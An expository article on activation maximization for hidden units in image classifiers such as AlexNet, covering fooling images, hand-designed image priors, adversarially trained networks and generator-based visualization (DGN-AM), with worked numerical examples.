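# Activation maximization for hidden units, and whether people recognise the images it produces

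## What is activation maximization?

Activation maximization is a technique for studying trained neural networks, most often networks that classify photographs. It is also called "feature visualization by optimisation", or simply "feature visualization". A researcher picks one computing element of the network and has a computer search for an image that makes this element respond as strongly as possible. The researcher then looks at the image and tries to infer what the element responds to. This inference can fail even when the search succeeds, because an image may excite the element very strongly without resembling anything a person recognises.

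### Units, layers and AlexNet

A neural network is made of units, also called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels of the image as input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer outputs the network's answer. During training, a computer gradually adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the answers are mostly right, without anyone deciding what the units in the middle layers should compute.

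Research on activation maximization usually uses convolutional networks for images. In a convolutional layer, each filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position, so a pattern gets the same response wherever it occurs. Each filter therefore produces a map of activations, which researchers call a channel. In this literature, "unit" often refers to an entire filter as well as a single element.

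Much of that work concerns AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the journal reprint of their original paper, that it has 60 million parameters and 650,000 neurons. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from every activation in the layer below. The last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters, each with a map of 13 by 13 activations. The fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 have 4,096 units each. The final layer, fc8, has 1,000 output units, one for each class, such as "candle" or "lawn mower". All the units before them are hidden units. Many published images come from CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet with similar accuracy. Both networks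 are small and shallow compared with later ones.

### From the cat's cortex to an optimisation problem

Neuroscientists had faced the same question about living cells half a century earlier. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting small spots of light and dark onto the retina. Retinal cells responded well to such spots, but the cortical cells hardly responded. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled one recording in which they got nowhere for three or four hours. Then, as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the apparatus, the cell "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, straight shadow cast on the retina by the edge of the glass, not to the dot, and it did so only when the line fell within a narrow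 range of orientations. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016), a history of this research, dates the episode to 1958. Hubel and Wiesel (1959) published their findings the next year in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*.

A cell's preferred stimulus is the one it responds to most strongly. In this case the experimenters found it by accident, since they had prepared spots and no spot would have worked. Any fixed set of stimuli may leave out the preferred one in the same way. There is little alternative with a living cell, but in an artificial network every weight is known, so a computer can calculate exactly how a unit's activation would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter.

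Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, used this fact to turn the search for a preferred stimulus into an optimisation problem, and they gave the method its name. They pointed out that looking only through the training or test images restricts the search needlessly, so they searched over all images of a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, which measures how large those values are overall). Their networks were small and trained on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For each unit they started from nine different random images, and were surprised that most of the nine searches ended in roughly the same pattern. They also tested each finished pattern on the other units in the layer, and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for.

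This result was encouraging, but Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked because the data were so simple. When they moved to patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single answer. A 12 by 12 grey patch has 144 numbers, while an input image for AlexNet, at 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, has about 155,000.

### The search, step by step

Write x for an image and a(x) for the activation that it produces in the chosen unit. The aim is to find

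x* = argmax a(x)

which means the image x* for which a(x) is as large as possible. Nobody can try every image, so researchers usually climb towards a maximum by gradient ascent. The gradient of a(x) is a list with one entry for each pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose a little. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, describe the basic procedure, which runs as follows.

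1. Start from a random image.
2. Run the image through the network and calculate the gradient of the chosen unit's activation with respect to every pixel value.
3. Change the image by a small step in the direction of the gradient: new x = old x + ε · ∂a/∂x, where ε is a step size that the researcher picks by trial.
4. Repeat until the activation passes some threshold or a set number of steps has gone by.

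To train a network, the computer uses calculus to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed. Activation maximization uses the same calculus to adjust the image instead. The weights stay fixed, so the resulting image can count as evidence about the network.

For example, suppose a unit takes a two-pixel image as input and has activation a = 2x₁ − x₂, where each pixel ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, so the activation rises when the first pixel gets brighter or the second gets darker. The procedure starts from the grey image (0.5, 0.5), where the activation is 0.5, and each step adds 0.1 times the gradient. The first step gives (0.7, 0.4) and an activation of 1.0, and the second gives (0.9, 0.3) and 1.5. The third step would push the first pixel to 1.1, so it is held at 1, and the image becomes (1, 0.2) with an activation of 1.8. After two more steps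 the image is (1, 0) and the activation is 2, the maximum for any permitted image. A person who looks at this image, white on the left and black on the right, can correctly infer that the unit responds to a bright first pixel next to a dark second one.

But the image does not reveal everything about the unit. A unit with weights of 5 and −0.1 would produce the same image, although it hardly depends on the second pixel. The image also depends on the limits placed on the input. Without any, this unit's activation could grow forever, so there would be no maximum to find. Erhan and colleagues fixed the input's norm. Under that constraint, the best input for a linear unit like this one is proportional to its weights. For a norm of 1, it is about (0.89, −0.45), and no photograph contains a negative pixel value. The constraint matters far more in a deep network, because a search without one tends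 to end in a fooling image, which excites the unit strongly but looks like noise to people.

In a deep network, the gradient no longer stays the same from step to step, and the activation, as a function of the image, can have many separate peaks. Gradient ascent climbs one of them, which may not be the highest. For a convolutional filter, the researcher must also choose whether to maximise the activation at a single position or across the whole channel, since a conv5 filter has 169 activations, one for each position on its map. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about the image classifier GoogLeNet, describes both options and uses the whole channel for most of its pictures.

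### Why synthesise an image when real ones exist?

An older and simpler way to study a unit is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the photographs that activate it most, commonly the top nine. These are always recognisable as photographs of something. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) calls such methods dataset-centric, in contrast to network-centric methods such as activation maximization, which in their basic form need only the network.

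Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, argue against relying on photographs to study a unit. The photographs must be similar to the images the network was trained on, and an outsider may not know what those were. Even a large dataset may lack the images that would be most informative about a unit, as Hubel and Wiesel's spots did. Photographs also contain many things at once, so if a picture of a lawn mower on grass excites a unit, we can't tell from that picture whether the unit is responding to the mower or the grass. If an image synthesised from scratch for the "lawn mower" unit also contains grass, they argue, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. *Feature Visualization* makes the more general point that optimisation separates what causes the activation from what merely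 accompanies the cause.

The natural images that activate a filter most strongly can be misleading about what it detects. Yosinski and colleagues found a conv5 filter whose top nine images suggested that it detected dog faces, and none of them contained flowers. When they watched its activations on live webcam video, it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. The images synthesised for this filter partly showed flowers, so in this case synthesis revealed a response that could not be seen from the top nine images.

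Synthesis needs no dataset when the search changes pixels directly. Later methods search among the pictures a generator network can draw, and somebody has to train that generator on a large collection of images, although these need not be the ones that trained the network under study. The lawn mower argument fails if the constraint that makes the images look natural also tends to put grass under lawn mowers, because the synthesised image is then no less ambiguous than the photograph. *Feature Visualization* similarly notes that constraints learned from real images give the most photorealistic results, but that it may be unclear what came from the network and what from the constraint. Researchers have since tested on human participants whether people learn more from synthesised images than from photographs.

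Synthesis also usually shows less of a unit's range than a dataset does. With a dataset, a researcher can look at photographs that excite the unit strongly, moderately or barely. A search usually returns one extreme example, which may be a poor guide to the moderate activations that make up much of the unit's normal activity. The objective also covers only one unit, so nothing in it prevents the image from exciting others in the layer. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that an image made for the "hartebeest" output is likely to excite the "impala" output too, since the two antelopes look alike.

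More fundamentally, single units may not be the right things to study. *Feature Visualization* shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and suggests from such cases that neurons may not be the natural way to divide up a network. Several units acting together may represent something that none of them represents alone. The article also reports that many images made for random combinations of units seemed interpretable, though a smaller share than for single units. This is some reason to keep studying units one at a time.

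### Why hidden units are the hard case

The image found for an output unit can be checked against the unit's label. The "candle" unit in fc8, for example, was trained to respond to photographs that people labelled as candles, and one can test whether the network classifies real candles correctly. The method has worked if the search produces an image that resembles a candle. If it produces coloured static instead, the search is probably at fault, because the unit has been shown to respond to candles.

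A hidden unit has no label, because training only makes it respond to whatever helps the final classification. Filter 151 in conv5, for example, responds to faces, although none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is "face". Yosinski and colleagues concluded that it was a face detector by moving about in front of a webcam and loading other pictures, and they found that the response survived changes of scale, pose and lighting. The nine natural images that activated it most were all human faces, and only further trials showed that it also responded to the faces of cats and lions.

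If the search returns an unrecognisable image for a hidden unit, the unit may still respond to an ordinary object, and the search failed to produce a recognisable image of it. Or the search may have worked, and the unit responds to something people have no name for, such as a texture, a fragment of an object or a mixture of unrelated things. The image alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A recognisable image is no easier to verify, because hidden units have no labels to confirm that they respond to what a person sees in the image.

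Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2016 that they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so the quantity being maximised does not indicate whether a person will be able to make sense of the result. They chose their search settings by looking for those that gave the best images, and wrote that there was no way to measure rigorously how interpretable an image is to humans. At that stage, the evidence that these images meant anything to people was largely the researchers' own impressions.

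## Why are unconstrained maxima unrecognisable?

Gradient ascent on pixels easily raises a unit's activation, but without further constraints the resulting image usually looks like coloured static. This is mostly because images have so many pixels, and a unit much simpler than the deeper ones in AlexNet is enough to demonstrate the effect.

### Many tiny changes add up

Take a unit whose activation is just a weighted sum of its inputs. The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Now take a photograph and move every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, going up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each move adds only about 0.00004 to the activation, but all the moves push in the same direction, so the activation rises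 by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Nobody could see the difference between the two pictures. If the same tiny changes were made in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and the activation would typically change by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. The unit is therefore far more sensitive to noise that matches its weights than to ordinary noise, which barely affects it.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of this argument. If each of n input values moves by ε and the average size of a weight is m, the activation grows by εmn. With more pixels, the activation can therefore grow more without a larger change to any single pixel.

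A search that starts from a blank or random image isn't limited to changes of 1/255. From mid-grey it can push every value to 0 or 1, which raises this unit's activation by about 753. The resulting image is a map of the signs of the weights, and it looks like noise unless neighbouring weights happen to have the same sign. Photographs activate the unit much less because their neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so positive and negative weights that lie side by side largely cancel out. Researchers call patterns that vary rapidly from one pixel to the next "high-frequency".

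The same thing happens with trained weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a single linear unit to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. The most damaging change to an image, the map of the weights' signs, did not look to people as if it had anything to do with 3s or 7s. Adding it at a strength of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much.

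Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the argument applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks are close enough to linear for it to apply, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easy. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found more non-linearity along the adversarial direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption. The figure of 5.9 therefore can't be used to predict the behaviour of a filter in conv5. But gradient ascent does not require linearity over a long distance. It recalculates the gradient at every step, so the activation only has to be roughly linear over each small step.

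### Fooling images and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a photograph changed slightly so that the network gives a different answer. In one case cited in a survey by Nguyen and colleagues, a network labelled an altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich". A fooling image starts from noise or a blank image, never becomes recognisable, and may end up far from any real image. The same gradients produce both kinds of image.

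The best-known study of fooling images is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). They had hoped to produce recognisable pictures, using LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and a version of AlexNet. They maximised the probability that the network assigned to a class, so the study concerns output units, not hidden ones.

Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm stores the best image so far for each class. It copies one at random, alters the copy at random, and replaces the stored image of any class for which the copy scores higher. One version started from noise and altered pixel values independently. The other evolved a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already bred recognisable pictures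 with this position-based encoding, so it was able to produce them.

For the digits, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, pixel-by-pixel evolution reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though it found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. The position-based version reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, compared with 86.7% for photographs that the network classifies correctly. Gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise, produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence. The researchers judged recognisability themselves.

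The images had some features of their target classes. One for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images also got the same label from networks that were not used to make them. Two copies of AlexNet with different random starting weights gave the same top label to about 64% of the images. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the match was 17 to 21%, far above the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

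Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by retraining the networks with fooling images as an additional class. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not help LeNet. On ImageNet, the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of the position-based encoding, so the drop in confidence is weak evidence that it would resist any other search.

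Goodfellow and colleagues replied that evolving images was unnecessary for fooling a network, at least on small images. They gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise, and for 98.35% of them it assigned a probability above one half to some digit. They concluded that the geometric structure in the evolved images came from the search procedure and wasn't needed to fool the network. If so, much of the appearance of an image that strongly excites a unit may also come from the method used to find it.

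### Hand-designed priors

Since so many images excite a unit, researchers add an image prior to steer the search towards the ones that people can interpret. The usual way is to subtract a penalty R(x), which is larger for images that look less natural:

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

Each step then follows two gradients, up the activation and down the penalty:

new x = old x + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

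Alternatively, the researcher applies an operation such as a slight blur to the image at every step and then adds the gradient of the activation as before. The operation does not need to have a gradient.

| Prior | What it does | What it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-norm penalty | pulls all values a little towards the average image | extreme brightness and colour |
| Total variation | penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | fine noise |
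| Blurring | smooths the image or the gradient at each step | high-frequency patterns |
| Jitter, rotation, scaling | shifts, turns or resizes the image at random before each step | patterns that need an exact alignment |
| Mean-image start | begins from the average of a group of real photographs | scattered fragments |

A pixel-norm penalty is the least effective prior against noise. For a linear unit, subtracting λ‖x‖² from the activation has the same effect as the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used. The best image, x = w/(2λ), is still proportional to the weights w, and λ only sets its contrast. In a deep network the penalty helps somewhat more. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the difference from the average image by 0.99 at each step and got more recognisable pictures, with an average confidence of 98.6%. When they added stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99% confidence,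 although some pictures became clearer. A prior therefore lowers the activation, and the researcher has to choose how much of a reduction to accept.

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. A row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has three jumps, and a row with 0, 0, 1, 1 has only one, although both contain the same amount of black and white. A penalty on the jumps is three times as large for the alternating row.

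Jitter suppresses fine patterns without a penalty term by shifting the image at random. If a fine checkerboard shifts by one pixel, black and white change places, and a pattern that excited the unit now inhibits it. A broad patch of colour hardly changes under the same shift. Over many random shifts, the fine pattern's contributions cancel while the patch's add up.

These priors are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines a norm penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise the features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which maximises directions spanning many units instead of single units, reports that unconstrained optimisation still often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples.

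### Fragments without a whole

With these priors, an image for "bell pepper" has smooth, shiny green surfaces, but it may show several scattered pieces and no whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues explain in their survey that most hand-designed priors only match the local statistics of natural images. Total variation compares a pixel with its neighbours and a blur mixes a pixel with those nearby, so neither depends on whether the stalk is attached to the pepper.

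Repeating an element often raises the activation. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from their evolved images, the network's confidence dropped slightly in many cases. If a second patch of green skin raises the activation, a search that changes pixels one by one can add the patch more easily than it can rearrange the image into one coherent object.

This leaves open whether the network learned what a whole pepper looks like. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues took the repetition as a sign that networks learn low- and middle-level features instead of global structure, since a network that had learned the overall structure of a fox should give a lower score to an image with many pairs of ears. In their later survey they were more cautious, writing that the fragments might also result from searching pixel by pixel. I think the caution is right, because a high score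 for an image with ten ears shows that extra ears don't lower the score, but not that the network ignores how the parts of a real fox fit together.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) produces images with far fewer duplicated fragments. Its search starts from the mean of similar photographs, smooths the image between steps, and later changes only the centre, so that it develops one object instead of starting new ones at the edges. But the mean image already contains a rough layout, so a single centred object in the final image is poor evidence that the unit prefers one. Learned priors, such as generator networks, later improved global structure more, and they raise the same doubt.

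### What do the noisy maxima mean?

Priors make the images clearer, but they may also hide a fact about the network. If the noisy maxima lie so far from any real image that they reveal little about how the network normally works, priors remove an artifact. But the noise may instead show patterns that the network is sensitive to and people can't perceive, in which case priors hide that sensitivity.

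Nguyen and colleagues favoured the explanation that the images lie outside the training data. A classifier only learns boundaries between classes, and training images may occupy a tiny part of the region on one side of a boundary. An image deep inside that region gets a high score even if it barely resembles a training image. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly concluded that such models behave reasonably only in a very thin region around the training data. If so, a prior does no harm, because it only restricts the search to images for which the unit's behaviour matters.

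Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make the case for real sensitivities in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, which means it helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst permitted small change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn non-robust features as readily as it learns features such as ears and tails.

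To show that such features exist, they changed each training photograph imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", and to a person the whole dataset looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. When the new labels were random, it got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Networks trained on the original data got 95.3% and 96.6%.

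A second version of the experiment largely rules out the possibility that the changes had leaked a little visible information about the new class into the pictures. In this version, a fixed rule determined each new label from the old one, such as dogs always becoming "cat", so a network that relied on visible features would have learned the wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%, well above chance, so the imperceptible changes must have carried information that holds for real photographs.

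This is strong evidence about small changes to photographs, but only indirect evidence about images grown from noise. In the linear example, the invisible change added 5.9 to the activation, while the unconstrained search added 753. A pattern may be informative when it is as faint as it is in photographs, but meaningless at full strength with no photograph underneath. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't exploit non-robust features, since another researcher had constructed such cases.

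*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, an article about a family of units in the classifier InceptionV1, argues more directly that every pixel that differs from the initial noise is there because it made the unit respond more strongly. Without a prior, this is nearly true by construction. It establishes that the pattern causes the activation, but not whether the pattern ever occurs in the images the network normally processes.

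People may be able to perceive these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they chose correctly at rates well above chance. This result fits with the starfish colours and baseball stitching in the fooling images, but guessing a computer's answer from a set of options is much easier than recognising an object unprompted.

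### Networks trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training offers a way to test both readings. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to make the average error on the training images small. Adversarial training makes the error small even after the worst permitted change δ to each image:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L measures the error and ε limits the size of the change. The network can no longer rely on features that a tiny change would reverse.

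In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a much deeper network than AlexNet, with standard and with adversarial training. They then maximised hidden units in its penultimate layer by plain gradient ascent with no image prior, starting from photographs and from noise. With the standard network, the activation rose but the images tended to look meaningless and often still resembled the starting point. With the adversarially trained network, recognisable features such as stripes or red limbs appeared. A given unit produced the same feature from different starting points, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that excited the unit most. The contrast is large, although the evidence is pictures for the reader to judge rather than ratings by participants.

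*Feature Purification* (2020) reports the same contrast for neurons in the deeper layers of ResNet-34, on images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues found an early hint of it when adversarial training on digits made their network's weights more localised and easier to interpret.

The finding counts against the simplest version of the idea that the maxima are noisy because they lie outside the data. A search that starts from noise goes just as far outside the data with an adversarially trained network, yet it produces a recognisable image. High dimension and pixel-by-pixel search can't be the whole explanation either, because both were the same for the two networks, so the difference must lie in what the networks learned.

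The result is also what Ilyas and colleagues would predict, since adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features. But it does not show that the noise in a standard network's maxima consists of *useful* features, because adversarial training suppresses any sensitivity to small changes, whether or not that sensitivity helps to classify photographs. *Feature Purification* attributes the same pictures to "dense mixtures" that build up in the weights during ordinary training and that robust training removes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names another cause in its title, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting them overlap. More recent work has kept the link to robustness without settling its cause. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), for instance, associates the high-frequency patterns in unregularised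 maxima with a network's sensitivity to adversarial examples.

Current evidence suggests that the noisy maxima reflect real properties of the trained network, some of which probably help it classify photographs. It is still unknown how much of the noise in any one hidden unit's image reflects those useful properties.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that priors added to make images recognisable hide features that standard networks use, so an explanation of such a network can't be both faithful and meaningful to people. They propose building the prior into training instead, which is how Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training. Their recognisable images need no prior during the search because training has already imposed one on the network, usually making it slightly less accurate. These images are evidence about the adversarially trained network's units, which may differ from the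 standard network's. A researcher who wants to understand an existing standard network, such as AlexNet, has to constrain the search and accept that the picture will leave out some of what excites the unit.

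## How does a generator network make the images recognisable?

Hand-designed priors remove much of the noise but often leave scattered fragments instead of a whole object. With a generator network, the search adjusts a short list of numbers, the latent code, instead of changing the image directly. The network, which has learned to draw realistic pictures, turns this code into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) introduced this method in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* and called it DGN-AM, short for "deep generator network activation maximization".

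### Training the generator

DGN-AM uses an existing generator from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. The generator inverts part of AlexNet. It is trained to reconstruct a photograph from the 4,096 activations that the photograph produces in layer fc6.

For each training photograph x, an encoder E, which is AlexNet up to fc6 with its weights fixed, computes the code h = E(x). The generator G draws an image G(h). Training then adjusts the generator's weights to reduce a weighted sum of three errors:

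λ₁ ‖G(h) − x‖² + λ₂ ‖C(G(h)) − C(x)‖² − λ₃ log D(G(h))

The first term compares the drawing with the photograph pixel by pixel. The second compares their features in a "comparator" C, which is AlexNet up to the pooled output of conv5. The third uses a discriminator D, a network trained at the same time as the generator to tell real photographs from drawings. D(G(h)) is the probability that D assigns to the drawing being real. The generator reduces the third term, −log D(G(h)), by producing drawings that D rates as more likely to be real. The term is 4.6 when that probability is 0.01 and 0.1 when it is 0.9.

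All three terms are useful because a generator can do well on any one of them without reproducing the photograph. The fc6 code does not record the exact position of every detail, so a generator trained with only the pixel term does best by averaging over the possible positions, which produces a blur. Dosovitskiy and Brox illustrate this with zebra stripes. If black is 0 and white is 1, a drawing with perfect stripes shifted by one stripe width is wrong by 1 at every pixel, while a plain grey rectangle is wrong by only 0.5. The feature term is more tolerant of such shifts, but many unnatural images produce nearly the same features as a photograph, and the discriminator is needed to rule out most of them.

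| Terms used in training | Photographs redrawn from fc6 |
|---|---|
| pixels only | over-smoothed |
| pixels and discriminator | sharp, but not the objects in the photograph |
| pixels and features | very noisy |
| features and discriminator | good, with artifacts at the borders and less stable training |
| all three | best |

The generator's layers also help with global structure. The first three are fully connected, so every number in the code can affect every part of the picture. The network then arranges 4,096 values as a 4 by 4 grid with 256 channels, and later layers double the grid's width and height six times while filling in detail.

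The redrawn photographs keep the main objects, their colours and their rough positions, but are far from exact copies. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the pixel distance between a photograph and its redrawing from fc6 was 55% of the average distance between two different photographs. This hardly matters for activation maximization, which has no original to recover and only requires a network that can draw many kinds of picture.

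### Searching over codes

A code has 4,096 numbers, about 38 times fewer than the 154,587 values of an input image for CaffeNet. Nguyen and colleagues look for the code

h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖], with λ = 0.005

where a is again the activation of the chosen unit and ‖h‖ is the norm of the code. The small penalty, called L2 regularisation, discourages codes with large values. The search runs as follows.

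1. Start from a random code h.
2. Let the generator draw G(h), and run this image through the network under study to get the activation.
3. Calculate the gradient backwards from the unit to the pixels, then from the pixels through the generator to the code.
4. Update the code: new h = old h + ε₁ · ∂a(G(h))/∂h − ε₂ · ∂R(h)/∂h, where R(h) is the penalty.
5. Clip every number in the code to the range from 0 to 3σ.
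6. Repeat, and keep the image drawn from the final code.

The weights of both networks stay fixed throughout, and only the code changes.

The clipping in step 5 keeps the code within the range of values that photographs produce. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 replaces negative sums with zero. To set the upper limits, Nguyen and colleagues ran ImageNet's validation photographs through the encoder and measured the standard deviation, σ, of each of the 4,096 activations. The search may not raise an activation above 3σ. They call the clipping a primitive prior and report that it substantially improves the images.

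Clipping helps because a generator is reliable only for codes like those it was trained on. But clipping limits each number in the code separately, so two fc6 units that never respond strongly to the same photograph can both be at 3σ. The generator must then produce an image from a combination that never occurred in training.

### Why the noise disappears

The gradient in step 3 comes from the chain rule. Write J for the table of derivatives ∂G/∂h, which has 154,587 rows, one for each pixel value, and 4,096 columns, one for each number in the code. Each entry gives the rate at which one pixel value changes as one code number rises. Then, leaving out the penalty and the clipping,

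∂a/∂h = Jᵀ · ∂a/∂x

and a small step of size ε along this gradient changes the image by about

Δx ≈ ε · J Jᵀ · ∂a/∂x

A search over pixels would change the image by ε · ∂a/∂x. A search over the generator's input uses the same noisy gradient but multiplies it by J Jᵀ, where J is the generator's Jacobian, so the image changes only in patterns that the generator can produce.

A four-pixel image shows the effect. Suppose the generator turns two code numbers into the image (h₁, h₁, h₂, h₂), so the left half is always one shade and the right half another. Suppose also that the unit's gradient with respect to the pixels is (3, −1, 1, −3). A search over pixels would change the image in these proportions, brightening the first pixel and darkening the one next to it. The gradient with respect to the code is (3 − 1, 1 − 3) = (2, −2), so a search over codes changes the image in the proportions (2, 2,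 −2, −2). This removes the alternation between neighbouring pixels but keeps the broad contrast between a bright left half and a dark right half. For a small step of ε times the gradient, the activation rises by 8ε instead of 20ε, because the generator can't produce the alternating part of the pixel gradient.

In the real case, the image can move in at most 4,096 independent directions at any step, out of 154,587. On average, only about 2.6% of the squared length of random noise lies within a set of directions that small. The directions are also far from random, because training has shaped them to turn one realistic picture into another. Changing one code number might alter the colour of a whole bird or the texture of the background.

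Blurring also filters the gradient, but it acts the same way everywhere and only over short distances. J Jᵀ can connect pixels at opposite ends of the image, and it changes with the code, so the filtering depends on the current image. This lets the method adjust a whole object at once.

The filter can prevent the search from finding what excites a unit. In the four-pixel example, a unit with the gradient (1, −1, 1, −1) gives a code gradient of (0, 0), so the search never moves, although a fine stripe would excite the unit strongly. If a unit responds most strongly to something the generator can't draw, the search will produce a picture of something else, or of nothing in particular. To test how much of the picture comes from the unit, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on altered photographs.

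A generator does not exclude every fooling image, because it only limits the search to images it can produce, and some of those are strange. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021), a study of monkey cortex that used a generator of this kind, points out that codes outside the training data may produce arbitrary images that don't resemble any object. This is partly an advantage for hidden units, because a unit may respond most strongly to a texture or a curve, which a generator restricted to whole objects could not show.

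### Why fc6?

A generator can learn to invert any layer, and Nguyen and colleagues compared generators trained on layers 3, 5, 6 and 7 of CaffeNet. With the convolutional layers (3 and 5), the search typically produced fragments repeated all over the image. The images had much more coherent global structure with the fully connected layers (6 and 7). Those from layer 6, called fc6, looked best to them, so they used that layer from then on.

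This reverses the order found when redrawing photographs, where lower layers work better. In Dosovitskiy and Brox's measurements, the pixel error is 43% from conv5, 55% from fc6 and 61% from fc7. A code that comes from a photograph is already consistent. If the photograph shows one robin, the conv5 activations for its beak, wing and tail are all in the right places, and the generator only has to draw them. Activation maximization has to create the whole code. Each conv5 activation describes one small region, so the search has to tune the regions separately, and nothing in the code determines whether the image contains one robin or four. An fc6 activation takes input from the entire image, and together these activations can represent the number, size and position of objects.

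Nguyen and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. Another possible explanation, compatible with theirs, is that convolutional codes are much longer and therefore harder to search. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the codes from both fully connected layers are short and also contain information about the whole image. Separating them would require testing a short code with only local information, or a long one with global information.

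### Hidden units and other networks

Because the generator had learned from full-sized photographs, Nguyen and colleagues were unsure whether it could produce the features that hidden units respond to most strongly, which are often small or unlike any object. They made images for hidden units in every layer of CaffeNet and compared them with images from multifaceted feature visualization, their earlier method with hand-designed priors. The two methods often indicated that a unit detected the same feature, and the generator's colours and textures looked more realistic. But it drew the faces of people and animals badly, which matters because several of the best-known hidden units respond to faces.

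*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* also studied a version of AlexNet trained to classify 205 kinds of scene, such as ballrooms and jail cells. Other researchers had already found the image regions that excited each unit in this network's conv5 layer and asked people to label them. The synthesised images mostly fitted these labels, and they showed that a unit labelled as detecting television screens also responded to people on the screen. According to the paper's supplement, the images for fc6 and fc7 seemed to blend different objects. This could mean that those units respond to several things, or that the generator was drawing from an incoherent code.

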